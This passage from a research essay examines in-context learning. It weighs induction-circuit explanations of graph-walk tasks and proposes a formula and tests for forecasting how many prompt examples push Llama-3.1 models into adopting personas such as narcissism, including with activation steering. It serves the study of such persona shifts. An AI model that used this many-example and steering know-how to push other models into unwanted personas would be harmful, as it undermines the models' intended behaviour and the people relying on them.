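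Copying could also produce a difference between the ring and the grid. In a walk of 1,400 words, each link in the ring appears about 44 times in each direction, compared with about 29 times for each link in the grid. A circuit that counts continuations therefore gets more evidence about each step in the ring. With only two graphs to compare, anything that slowed learning on the grid would look like a penalty for complexity.

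Kowalyshyn and colleagues also patched the final position's residual stream from a run on one graph into a run on the other. Patching in late layers raised the probability of steps that never appeared in the receiving prompt. However, by that depth the patched activations may already have contained the words predicted in the original run. The researchers conclude that copying and structural inference operate together, while *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that induction circuits can fully explain performance on the grid task. The curve is compatible with both explanations.

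### Making the forecast in advance

If the formula is right, three measurements on short prompts are enough to predict the crossover. The log-odds without examples give b, the increase from the first example gives γ, and a third measurement, with more examples, gives α. In the worked example, the log-odds are −6, −5 and −4 after zero, one and four examples. The total increase doubles from 1 to 2 between one example and four, so α is 0.5 and the predicted crossover is at 36 examples.

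Such a forecast is very sensitive to error. If the probability after four examples were 1.6% instead of 1.8%, the predicted crossover would be at about 51 examples. Distinguishing those two probabilities reliably would take tens of thousands of sampled answers. Reading the probabilities directly from the model is more precise, but they still vary with the choice of examples.

Steering could make the measurements easier by moving the crossover into short prompts. In the worked example, steering that adds 5, 4 or 3 to the log-odds puts the crossover at one, four or nine examples. Researchers could fit the formula to results from these short prompts, then use it to predict the crossover without steering, which is at 36 examples. The steering would have to stay within the range where its effect is linear. Bigelow and colleagues' data already contain the combinations of steering strength and example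 count that this test needs.

All of this still involves fitting the formula to the behaviour in question. To forecast the behaviour before any fitting, a researcher would need to know how much evidence each example provides and how quickly later examples lose their value. These parameters may not carry over between models, since Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, much sooner than the 8B model. They also differ between behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, narcissism needed more examples than the other personas and responded less to weak steering.

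*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) used a controlled task and varied how often an example helps to identify the hidden task, so the average evidence per example can be calculated in advance. The expected total grows linearly with the number of examples, and results from five small trained transformers supported the prediction that errors fall rapidly as examples accumulate. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much evidence a question and answer provides about a language model's persona. Predicting the shift in persona would also require explaining why later examples count for less, which could be because the examples overlap or because the model combines them imperfectly.

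Prompts with mixed examples would test the formula more strictly without adding parameters. Bigelow and colleagues' derivation counts examples that contradict the behaviour as evidence against it, but they tested only consistent prompts. If a quarter of the examples contradict the behaviour, the net evidence halves. In the worked example, the log-odds become −6 + √N/2, and the crossover moves from 36 examples to 144. A researcher could fit the formula to consistent prompts and publish the predicted crossover for mixed ones before running the model on them.
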